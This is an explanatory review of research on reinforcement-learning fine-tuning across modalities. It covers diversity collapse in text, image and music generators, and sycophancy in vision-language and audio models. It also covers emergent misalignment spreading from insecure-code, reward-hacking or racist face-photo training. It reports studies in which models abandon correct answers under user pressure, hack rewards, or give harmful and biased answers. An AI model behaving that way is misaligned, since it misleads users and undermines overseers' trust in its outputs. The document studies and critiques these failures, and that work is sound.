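$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)}.$$

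Suppose two jokes are equally good but the base model produces one of them 10 times as often. With no typicality bias, $\alpha$ is zero and the ratio stays at 10. If $\alpha\beta = 2$, the exponent is 3 and the ratio becomes 1,000. Typicality bias therefore reduces diversity even among equally good answers, whose relative odds training would otherwise leave unchanged.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more probable answer tended to receive a higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to compute the probabilities. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of the preference may be for text that is easier to read.

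The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the test used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. On the fitted reward scale, the exponent would then be about 1.06 at $\beta = 10$ and 6.7 at $\beta = 1000$, so the bias might matter only under strong optimization pressure. The bias comes from the raters' own preferences, and as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, collecting more preference data does not remove such effects.

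The original objective also causes part of the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues changed only the reward, raising it for good but improbable outputs by just enough to make all good outputs equally likely at the optimum. In the formula above, this corresponds to $\alpha = -1/\beta$, which makes the exponent zero. The change increased variety without lowering quality, both in language models and in models that generate molecules.

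Fine-tuned models can still produce many of the missing answers, so much of the narrowness is in which answer they give first. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke, the average diversity score rose from 30.0 to 62.5 out of 100. Asking for five jokes without probabilities gave 58.8, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that requesting probabilities worked about as well as requesting every answer.

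### How much variety do image generators lose?

Studies of images usually generate several pictures, measure the distance $d$ between every pair and take the average:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The choice of $d$ determines what counts as variety. Distances between CLIP embeddings mostly reflect what a picture shows, because CLIP is trained to match pictures with text. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's internal responses at corresponding positions, giving more weight to differences that people notice. It is sensitive to texture and layout, so moving a dog from left to right can produce a large LPIPS distance and a small CLIP distance. DreamSim, trained on people's judgments of which pictures look alike, responds to layout and pose as well as subject.

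In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used four measures of diversity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after training on PickScore. Two were average distances based on DreamSim and CLIP. The other two were recall, which estimates how much of the base model's range the new pictures cover, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct pictures. Among other changes, the researchers' own method, DRIFT, adds a reward for differing from other pictures generated for the same prompt.

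| Version | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 79 | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 37 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 44 | 0.55 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 45 | 0.92 |

Ordinary GRPO training reduced diversity by 49% when measured with DreamSim and by 80% when measured with recall, so the size of the loss depends on the metric even for one model and one training run.

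DRIFT's extra reward was based on DreamSim. Compared with ordinary GRPO, DRIFT recovered 52% of the lost variety on that measure, but only 12% to 20% on the other three. A diversity score used in training becomes another proxy reward. Liu, Li and colleagues limit the size of their diversity reward because noisy, low-quality pictures can also look very different from one another. However, DRIFT reached a much higher PickScore reward than GRPO, so its advantage in variety would be larger at equal reward.

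Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the loss with an equation from evolutionary theory. Let $w_k$ be the share of pictures of type $k$, such as a particular pose or style, let $\bar r_k$ be their average reward, and let $\bar r$ be the average over all pictures. Under idealized training without a penalty,

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r).$$

If the averages for each type stay fixed, the solution is $w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$. This is the exponential formula again, with training time in place of $\beta$, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. The equation contains nothing specific to images. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general argument that maximizing expected reward itself causes the collapse, so the usual explanations (too little exploration and too weak a penalty)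 are incomplete.

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise in steps, a process with no exact counterpart in text generation. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of these steps accounts for about two-thirds of the variety among finished pictures. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those early steps, because its formula divides by the variance of the added noise, which is largest there. The penalty could therefore protect variety less well in a diffusion model than in a language model.

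Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, also found that changes to the early steps affected the result most. They trained a face generator on an aesthetic score and plotted 1,000 faces from before training and 1,000 from after. The new faces clustered around the base model's highest-scoring face, as one would expect if training concentrates on high reward. But two-dimensional plots of CLIP embeddings, like this one, can hide variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured at most 41% of the variation.

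### A piano model that improved before it narrowed

In music, moderate training can improve a model's pieces, but longer training can make them alike. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a model that writes piano music as a sequence of note symbols. Software played each piece on a sampled piano, and a second model scored the first 10 seconds by predicting how much people would enjoy the recording.

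Fourteen listeners rated excerpts from the new model, trained for 200 steps with a KL penalty, 1.22 points higher on average than the base model's on a scale of 1 to 10. The new pieces had fewer silent beats, a wider range of pitches and more variation in loudness, so a typical piece was more varied. But the pieces had also become more alike in their number of notes, as most now had about 70, while some of the base model's had very few.

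The researchers then trained for 1,000 steps, with and without the penalty. The predicted enjoyment rose further, and they report a dramatic loss of diversity. As evidence, they averaged 1,000 pieces' piano rolls, which are grids of pitch against time. A clear pattern appears in the average when many pieces play the same notes at the same moments, and longer training produced such patterns. This method can miss repetition, because one tune played in many keys would average to a blur. The listeners rated only the 200-step model, so their scores don't show whether people would have enjoyed the repetitive pieces.

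A listener who hears one excerpt might not notice any loss of diversity. But listeners could hear the problem in a single recording of the monotone Korean voice, because its pitch varied less within each sentence.

### Do people also prefer typical pictures and music?

*Verbalized Sampling* shows that people prefer typical text, but they may not prefer typical pictures or music. Testing this would require pairs of pictures or pieces of music of equal quality, people's choices between them, and a measure of how typical each one is. Music written as symbols would be the easiest to test, because a model like the one in *SMART* gives an exact probability for every piece. Probabilities are harder to compute for diffusion models, and they can mislead, because a plain, smooth image may be more probable than a typical photograph. A picture's distance from the average of the base model's pictures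 for the same prompt might be a better measure of how typical it is.

*SMART* offers some indirect evidence. Jonason and colleagues scored recordings of 11 real performances for predicted enjoyment. A Chopin waltz received 7.60 and a popular piece by Ludovico Einaudi 7.41, while works by the experimental composers Conlon Nancarrow and John Cage received 6.40 and 5.96. This looks like a preference for the familiar, although a live version of the Beatles' "Blackbird" scored only 6.27 and the recordings differed in sound quality.

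Training on the same score also made the piano model depart from its usual output by using a wider pitch range and more notes outside the scale. That usual output included silent beats, so listeners may have preferred better music, whether or not it was typical.

Typicality alone also doesn't easily explain the over-saturated pictures that Hong and colleagues got by training on human preferences, because a reward for resembling the base model's usual pictures would not make the colors more vivid. Typicality bias could still help explain why faces become alike, but unequal scores are enough to produce that effect. For now, the typicality explanation has direct support in text, and developers of image or music models should not assume that it applies to their models.

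### When is one way of acting enough?

Whether loss of diversity is a failure depends more on the task than on the modality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* limits its criticism to problems where the goal is a diverse set of good outcomes. By that standard, a robot that always grips a drawer handle the same way has not failed, because its user just wants the drawer open. A chatbot that always solves a certain kind of equation by the same method has not failed either, but one that repeats the same joke every morning to a user who wants different jokes has.

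Losing alternatives can still hurt a robot's performance. If a chair blocks its usual path to the drawer, the robot needs another approach, and training may have made the other approaches too rare to appear. Later training also becomes less effective, because it mostly reweights what the policy already does.

A narrow policy also repeats the same mistake. In Luo and colleagues' stacking task, the robot's growing preference for one position helped when the correct cube was there and hurt when a similar-looking decoy was there. Measuring how far apart the robot's movements are, as researchers do with pictures, would not distinguish these cases. A better test would block the usual route or rearrange the objects and measure whether the robot can still do the task.

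### Which diversity scores can be compared?

| Study | Outputs | Measure of variety | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | answers to the same request | text embeddings | answers to unrelated requests |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | answers to the same request | text embeddings, labeled ideas | answers with different ideas |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | pictures for a fixed set of prompts | DreamSim, CLIP, recall, Vendi score | base model |
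| Liu, Huang and colleagues | pictures | DreamSim and others | model after ordinary GRPO |
| Jonason and colleagues | pieces from random prompts | averaged piano rolls | base model |

One difference is whether a study compares outputs for the same prompt or for different ones. If $e$ is an output's embedding and $x$ its prompt, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}(e \mid x)] + \mathrm{Var}_x(\mathbb{E}[e \mid x]).$$

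Diversity includes both variety among outputs for the same prompt and variation between prompts. A generator that learns to follow instructions more exactly may produce less variety for each prompt but more variation between prompts. One that draws the same face for every prompt has less variation between prompts. Averaging piano rolls from random prompts mixes the two kinds of diversity.

Diversity measures also differ in how much they respond to surface or meaning. Fifty comparisons of time to a river can all be worded differently but contain one idea, just as fifty portraits can show the same face in different light. A count of distinct ideas would detect the repetition in both sets, while a measure of wording or texture could miss it.

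Even similar scores can mean different things. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a CLIP diversity of 0.11 after GRPO training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, poems that language models wrote from ordinary prompts had an average diversity score of 11.4%. These scores don't show that the images and poems were equally repetitive, because the embeddings came from different networks, and typical distances between embeddings vary by network.

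Diversity scores can also be hard to compare within one modality. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with their method and reported a DreamSim diversity of 0.152. Liu, Li and colleagues tested the same method with the same generator and reward and reported 0.440. The method's diversity gains over ordinary GRPO in the same study were much closer, at 19% in the original tests and 17% in the later ones. A single agreement like this could be luck, but it suggests that changes within each study are a better basis for comparison than raw scores.

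## Is sycophancy the same when the evidence is an image or a sound?

Changes within a single study are also the best evidence about sycophancy, because studies measure it in very different ways. Most of them test models that answer in text, and only the form of the evidence varies between a passage, a picture and a recording.

### How a reward comes to favor agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy in language models is that reward models learn from human raters to favor agreement, and optimization then amplifies this preference. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to choose answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt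 also judges the answers, but this is still a conjecture.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without teaching the reward model to favor it on average. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time for nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time for the tenth, where the user's claim is absurd. They then choose agreement in about 54% of all comparisons. But in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average of the log-odds, about −0.09 here, so answers that correct the user score higher on average.

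Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how often real reward models give higher scores to agreement. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger for challenges than for suggestions.

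These scores predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. Choosing among more samples made the model endorse the mistake more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often where correction did. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so optimization could in principle reduce sycophancy overall. But Shapira and colleagues report a comparison in which a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its counterpart without that training.

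This explanation does not require the evidence to be text. However, the experiments with pictures and sounds test finished models, not the rewards used to train them, so they can show that sycophancy recurs but not that a reward for agreement caused it. Many vision-language models are also built on a language model and may have inherited sycophancy from it. A direct test would give a reward model a picture and a user's mistaken claim about it, then have it score answers that endorse the claim and answers that correct it.

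### A picture or a description of it

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, asked models yes-or-no questions about objects' presence, number, position and color, giving them either a picture or a written description of it. They recorded each answer, then repeated the question with a user's opinion added, in six variations. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed.

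| Model | Flip rate with picture | Flip rate with description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.44% | 13.54% |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.06% | 0.14% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.56% | 5.00% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.68% | 2.08% |
| GPT-4o | 12.36% | 7.50% |

The text condition was easier because every description contained the answer. With a picture, a model has to find the boy's shirt and judge its color, whereas the description states that the shirt is blue. When the user gave no opinion, InternVL2-76B scored 683 out of 800 with pictures and 795 with descriptions. The difference in flip rates therefore can't be attributed to modality alone.

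The flip rate also counts changes toward the right answer. When the user suggested the wrong answer, InternVL2-76B's score with pictures fell from 683 to 440, while its score with descriptions stayed at 795. GPT-4o's score with pictures instead rose from 677 to 714 after the wrong suggestion and fell to 632 after the right one. It fell furthest, to 513, when the user rejected a correct first answer. GPT-4o's flip rate therefore reflects general instability as well as deference.

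### Written and spoken questions

A study of sound offers a closer match. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, introduced SYAUDIO, a benchmark of 4,319 audio questions. Some of these are arithmetic problems and moral scenarios that a speech synthesizer read aloud from existing text, so the written and spoken versions contain the same words. The misleading susceptibility score is

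$$\text{MSS} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_i^{(2)} \neq \hat y_i^{(1)}\right],$$

where $C$ is the set of questions that the model first answered correctly, and $\hat y_i^{(1)}$ and $\hat y_i^{(2)}$ are its answers before and after a misleading cue. The score is simply the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The cues include negative feedback, "Are you sure?", a wrong suggestion, and a false assumption built into the request.

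| Model | Both written | Only cue spoken | Only question spoken | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 34.76% | 42.42% | 45.09% | 80.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59% | 5.64% | 4.08% | 20.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini family | 3.79% | 7.24% | 6.41% | 23.88% |
| Average | 14.05% | 18.44% | 18.52% | 41.51% |

Qwen2-Audio pulls the average up, but all three rows show the same pattern. Speaking only the cue or only the question adds a few points for most models. Speaking both gives an average rate of 41.5%, and 20.5% for Gemini. If the two effects simply added up, those rates would be about 23% and 6%.

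The researchers suggest that a model retains spoken evidence less reliably and treats a spoken remark as a stronger signal to agree. A simpler possibility is that a model given two recordings mixes them up. The score counts any changed answer, so confusion would look like sycophancy. For cues that implied a particular wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the model's new answer matched it. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the two matched more than 60% of the time, whereas a random switch among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. This rules out confusion alone in the main tests, but those tests used written cues, and the largest effect appeared with spoken ones.

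After a cue meant to correct a wrong answer, the models reached the right answer 30.6% of the time when everything was written and 22.7% when everything was spoken. If speech had only made them more deferential, they should have accepted more corrections too. But some cues only rejected the first answer, so the models still had to work out the right one.

### Deference, weak perception or reliance on text

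A model might see what a picture shows and side with the user anyway. It might be unsure what the picture shows and rely on the user's opinion to decide. Or it might give written words more weight than pictures, whoever wrote them. Only the first is sycophancy in the ordinary sense, but all three can produce the same wrong answer.

Pi and colleagues favor weak perception as the explanation, and tested it by lowering the resolution of the pictures. At one-sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rates of three models rose by 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the gaps of 5 to 13 points between pictures and descriptions. But the blurring may not have made the task much harder, since InternVL2-76B scored the same at both resolutions when it was given no opinion. In a similar test with sound, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues added café or forest noise. The models'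 first answers stayed about as accurate as before, and the noise had no consistent effect on sycophancy.

Larger differences in difficulty have a larger effect on sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) attached correct and incorrect hints to about 2,000 questions about images. Wrong hints barely changed accuracy on questions about words in the image (82% to 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79% to 77% for Qwen-VL-Max). On visual puzzles, they lowered Gemini's accuracy from 61% to 34% and Qwen's from 43% to 3%. With correct hints, Qwen solved every puzzle. It seems to have copied the hint almost regardless of the picture, even on puzzles it could solve alone.

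Sounds show a similar contrast. A false assumption in the request overturned 46% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers on a set of questions about everyday sounds, speech and music, but only 2% on spoken arithmetic. Once the model has understood the words, it can check an arithmetic claim by calculating, but it has no similar way to check whether a faint noise was a dog.

Weak perception can also strengthen the effect of a reward for agreement. In the formula given earlier, training changes a behavior most when the base policy is about as likely to show it as not. The same biased reward could therefore make a model much more sycophantic about pictures it reads poorly than about text it reads well.

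*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) provides evidence that models can rely on misleading text even when it is not a user's opinion. The test paired images of abnormal scenes with false text. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it processed both together. It scored 63.7% when one call to the model described the image and a second call decided on the answer, although the first call still had access to the text. Withholding the text from the first call raised the score to 84.2%. GPT-5.1 could therefore extract much of the evidence from the images, but failed to use it when it processed them with the text in a single step. Most of the improvement came from separating the steps, so the false text was only part of the problem. The best arrangement varied by model, and some models read images better with the accompanying text.

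Attention measurements weakly support the same conclusion. When Pi and colleagues added a user's opinion, the share of attention on image tokens in the tenth layer fell to 59% of its earlier value, compared with 66% for text tokens. The gap is small, and attention doesn't directly show what determined the answer.

Another explanation is that models reason less when the evidence is an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) presented the same text as ordinary tokens and as a picture of text. Models often answered the picture version worse, which the paper attributes to less step-by-step reasoning. A researcher could use this method to improve on Pi and colleagues' experiment by showing each description as a picture of text, which would change the modality but not the information. To separate deference to the user from reliance on text, the researcher could have the user make a false claim in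 one version and put the same claim in an unrelated caption in another.

### What newer models do under pressure

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models that reason in writing before answering. The researchers kept only the questions about images that a model had first answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer. When the assertion came in the same prompt as the question, Gemini 3 Flash adopted it 17% of the time, Grok 4.2 37%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 40%, GPT-5.4-Mini 43% and Mistral Small 4 60%. Reasoning does not prevent sycophancy, and the researchers found no consistent relation between the length of the reasoning and how often a model yielded.

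Simply stating the wrong answer worked best, succeeding 58% of the time on average. Claims of authority succeeded 45% of the time, appeals to what other people think 40%, and expressions of confidence 24%. If social deference were the main cause, claims of authority should have worked better than a bare statement. Models may instead treat the statement as information given in the problem. When the user repeated the pressure by objecting after the model had answered, Grok's sycophancy rate fell from 37% to 11%, while Claude's rose from 40% to 51%.

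The highest rates came from yes-or-no questions about pathology images. Judges found signs of yielding in the reasoning in 64% of those cases with a single prompt and 71% when the objection came afterwards (96% for Claude). But before any pressure, the models had answered only 53% to 66% of the pathology questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses.

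A model in that position has good reason to listen to the user. Suppose it reads a slide correctly 60% of the time and the user is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the user is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 73\%.$$

If a model can't read an image reliably, changing its answer when a user disagrees would be sensible. Frequent changes of answer on hard images are therefore poor evidence of deference unless the researchers also measure how reliable the model's own reading is, for example by asking the same question several times.

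Islam and colleagues also tested whether the altered reasoning causes the wrong answer. They took questions on which a model had given in to every kind of pressure and replaced its reasoning with what it had written before the pressure. The image and the user's claim stayed in the prompt, and the model gave only a final answer. On mathematical problems with figures, this restored 79.2% of the correct answers, so the user's claim caused most of these errors by changing the reasoning. On pathology images, it restored only 31.4%. A pathology answer depends less on a chain of deductions, and the original reasoning may have been weak. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.4-Mini recovered only half of its correct mathematical answers.

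### Answering when there is nothing to see

Some researchers use "sycophancy" for failures that involve no user opinion. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with a black frame and asked the original question. They counted a case as visual sycophancy if the model still gave an ordinary answer even though the black frame clearly changed its output probabilities and made statements such as "The image is completely black" more likely. This happened in 28.1% of 9,000 cases. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9% because its test wrongly counted many explicit refusals as answers.

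In all nine models, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the image had been replaced with a black frame, with at least 99% accuracy. A failure to detect the missing image therefore can't explain the invented answers, although detecting a black frame is much easier than reading a pathology slide.

The rate was much lower in the newer generation of models. It was 25.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 40.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version, but 3.9% and 0.9% for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Using images therefore does not make the fault unavoidable. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in post-training caused the drop, but they could not separate these from other changes between generations.

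A model can avoid answering questions about a black frame and still yield to users. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the behavior in an image was morally wrong, then disputed the answer without giving new evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B, which almost never answered about a black frame, reversed its judgment on 10.9% of images in one collection and 19.5% in another. On the same collections, open models averaged 33.5% and 42.9%, and proprietary models averaged 7.3% and 16.4%.

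Some reversals were not deference. After the dispute, the small Qwen2-VL-2B called every image in the second collection morally wrong, including those it had already called wrong. Its 73% reversal rate is therefore the share of images it had first judged acceptable. A deferential model would have reversed its judgments in both directions.

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) uses "sycophancy" in yet another way, for judges that give high marks without citing evidence. Six small vision-language models scored how well AI-generated portraits matched written descriptions. An evaluation counted as sycophantic if the score was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation mentioned less than 30% of the description's details, weighted by distinctiveness. The rate ranged from 6.0% to 22.3% and was highest for the smallest model. No user had expressed a view, so the measure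 detects unjustified generosity, or sometimes just a brief explanation. It still matters for reward hacking, because a generator trained on such a judge's scores could earn high marks for portraits that ignore the description.

All of the models in these studies predate the strongest systems of late 2026. The Qwen results show that one new generation can cut a failure rate by a factor of more than six, so the measured rates may be a poor guide to current models. The comparison between modalities could be a better guide if newer models still interpret text more reliably than images and sounds.

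### Can an image generator be sycophantic?

Drawing something false is usually the correct behavior for an image generator. A user who asks for a snowman on a tropical beach hasn't expressed a belief about where snowmen are found, so the output should show what the user asked for. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) treats faithful depiction of contradictory prompts as the goal and tries to improve it.

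Sycophancy requires a user who asks for accuracy but holds a mistaken belief. For example, a user might ask for an accurate diagram of the Earth and the Sun and add, "I think the Sun goes around the Earth." A researcher could repeat the request without the remark and compare the two diagrams. If the remark made the generator draw the Sun orbiting the Earth, it followed the user's belief over the request for accuracy.

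That comparison needs a control, because many generators draw whatever the prompt mentions. The researcher could write a second prompt that attributes the same belief to someone else and says it is wrong. If the generator still drew the Sun orbiting the Earth, it would have misread the prompt, and its first diagram would be weak evidence of deference. It's unclear whether anyone has run this test.

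Training could produce this kind of sycophancy. If a prompt contains a false belief, a reward for matching the prompt may favor a picture that matches the belief. An easy way to check whether existing rewards do this is to score an accurate and an inaccurate diagram under the same prompt.

### Robots that act whatever the user wants

Robots often carry out instructions they should decline, but not necessarily out of deference to the user. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) classifies the instructions a robot should not carry out as given. Some name an absent object, fit several objects or leave the goal unclear. Others ask for something physically impossible or beyond the robot's abilities, or rest on a false premise, such as a request to close a drawer that is already shut. Absent objects and false premises come closest to sycophancy because the user is wrong about the scene, whereas a user who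 gives an ambiguous instruction may have no false belief.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six versions of vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. When the instruction was empty, the robot started moving in every episode. Five of the six policies often completed a task that nobody had requested.

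Other experiments suggest that robots repeat memorized movements. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given a string of random letters as its instruction still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket, as it had learned to do in that scene. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot reached for its usual place. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that when the instruction named a different object in view, every policy tested mostly picked up the scene's original target. Ignoring instructions in this way is the opposite of sycophancy, in which a robot would follow its user too far.

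In two versions of the robot model GR00T that Jang and colleagues tested, the instruction did determine which task the robot performed, but not whether it started. The robot moved even when the task was infeasible. Training demonstrations usually show a robot doing something, so the models may have had few examples of standing still.

A robot that does nothing when given a task with a false premise has not necessarily recognized the problem. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each false-premise task with a valid version that has the same starting state. It treats inaction as evidence of refusal only if the robot can do the valid task and suppresses the related movements in the invalid one. In navigation, *VLN-NF* (2026) gave agents a way to report that an object was not there, but simply adding this option could make them give up before searching properly.

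A test for sycophancy in a robot would keep the goal fixed and change only the user's stated belief. One instruction could be "bring me the clean cup" and the other "bring me the clean cup, I think it's the red one", with the red cup visibly dirty. If the robot reliably brought the clean cup after the first instruction and the dirty one after the second, it would have followed the user's belief over what its camera showed. A control could mention the red cup without expressing a belief, to check whether the robot just reaches for any object named.

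The robot rewards described earlier may be poorly suited to teaching this behavior. Robometer's scores hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named, so a robot would earn little extra reward for matching a user's mistaken belief about which drawer to open. A reward model whose scores depended more on the instruction could reward the robot for fetching the dirty cup.

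## Does misbehavior learned in one modality spread to others within a model?

Models are often more sycophantic when the evidence is an image or a sound, but studies of finished models can't show carry-over, the spread of a failure from one modality to another within a model. A developer who fine-tunes a multimodal assistant on photographs needs to know whether carry-over happens to decide whether to retest the assistant's answers to written questions.

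### Emergent misalignment

Research on language models gives some reason to expect misbehavior to spread between modalities. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence to someone who wanted money fast. They call this broad misbehavior from narrow training "emergent misalignment". It differs from a jailbreak, in which a model complies with a harmful request. The effect did not occur when the training data gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class, so it seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code itself.

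OpenAI found the same effect after training models to give wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects, but not after training them on correct answers.

Learning to hack a reward can make a language model broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), for models that had learned to hack in the company's own training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the effect outside Anthropic's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found some misalignment, but say the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much about a remedy they tried. If the effect crossed modalities, a multimodal model that learned to hack an image reward by over-saturating its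 pictures might also write misaligned text.

### Training on photographs of faces

Gulati and Raval ran the most direct test of carry-over. They used Gemma3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters that takes images and text as input and produces text. They trained it on 1,500 photographs of faces, each paired with a question that invited a stereotype, and with a racist answer to it. One question asked whether a teenager was already involved in street crime. They then tested the model on 250 questions about everyday photographs and on 150 text-only prompts about general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. A larger vision-language model scored how misaligned each answer was, from 0 to 100.

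They also varied how much of the model the training could change. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ fixed and learns an addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, training adjusts 16,000 numbers at rank 8 and 256,000 at rank 128, instead of a million.

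| LoRA rank | Questions about photographs | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

Before this training, the model scored 1.37 on the questions about photographs. At rank 128, misbehavior learned from pictures of faces spread to text-only prompts. At rank 8, it spread to unrelated photographs but to hardly any text-only prompts, so a developer who tested that model only in text would have thought it safe. The exact score for rank 8 is uncertain. Gulati and Raval give the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a rank-128 model trained on only 10% harmful data, so one of the two may be a misprint.

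Part of the gap between photographs and text could come from where the model stored what it learned. Training adjusted both the layers that process images and the layers that process language, but a text-only prompt never passes through the image layers, so anything learned there can't affect the answer.

### What else could explain the gap?

The scores overstate how often the model misbehaved, because the researchers sampled three answers to each prompt and counted only the worst. If every answer scored either 0 or 100, with the same chance of 100 for every prompt, a worst-of-three score of 70.71 would correspond to an average of about 34, and 41.19 to about 16. Counting only the worst answer doesn't create the gap between the two scores. Gulati and Raval also report that averaging the three answers gave the same upward trend with rank.

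The choice of test prompts is a more serious problem. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned language models on harmful answers that combined one of three topics with one of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. It also appeared more often on prompts that left room for a coherent harmful answer, and a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves little. In the faces experiment, the model learned to answer questions about a picture, and the photograph test used the same task. The text-only prompts used other tasks and may have left less room for harm. The gap could therefore mostly reflect the difference in tasks, not modality.

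The two tests were also scored differently, because the judge's instructions counted misdescribing a picture as a sign of misalignment, which can't happen with text-only prompts. One fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that was not in the photograph and scored 95. That answer may reflect damage to the model's vision more than a harmful disposition.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that common tests of emergent misalignment confuse it with lost ability in this way. Their benchmark measures ability separately and compares each harmful fine-tune with a control trained on good answers to the same prompts. Gulati and Raval's dataset has a safe answer for every question, so they could easily have trained such a control. But the lowest share of harmful answers they tried was 10%, so none of their runs shows what training on the safe answers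 alone would have done.

Gulati and Raval tried two ways to undo the misalignment. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated collection lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. Subtracting the average difference between the misaligned and original models' internal activations lowered it to 50.36 at best. They think such a subtraction can work because misalignment occupies few dimensions. Ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activations. But the original model's activations might be just as concentrated, in which case the figure would be weak evidence about misalignment.

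### How reliable is the effect in language?

Carry-over between modalities can hardly be more reliable than emergent misalignment itself, and researchers disagree about how reliable that is in text. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Emergent misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, while three others showed it in one.

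The broad misbehavior also tended to appear late. On average, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misbehavior appeared. If misbehavior spreads late within text, it may spread to a second modality later still. So Gulati and Raval's low text score at rank 8 could mean that training stopped before the misbehavior reached text. Testing the model at several points during training would show whether this happened.

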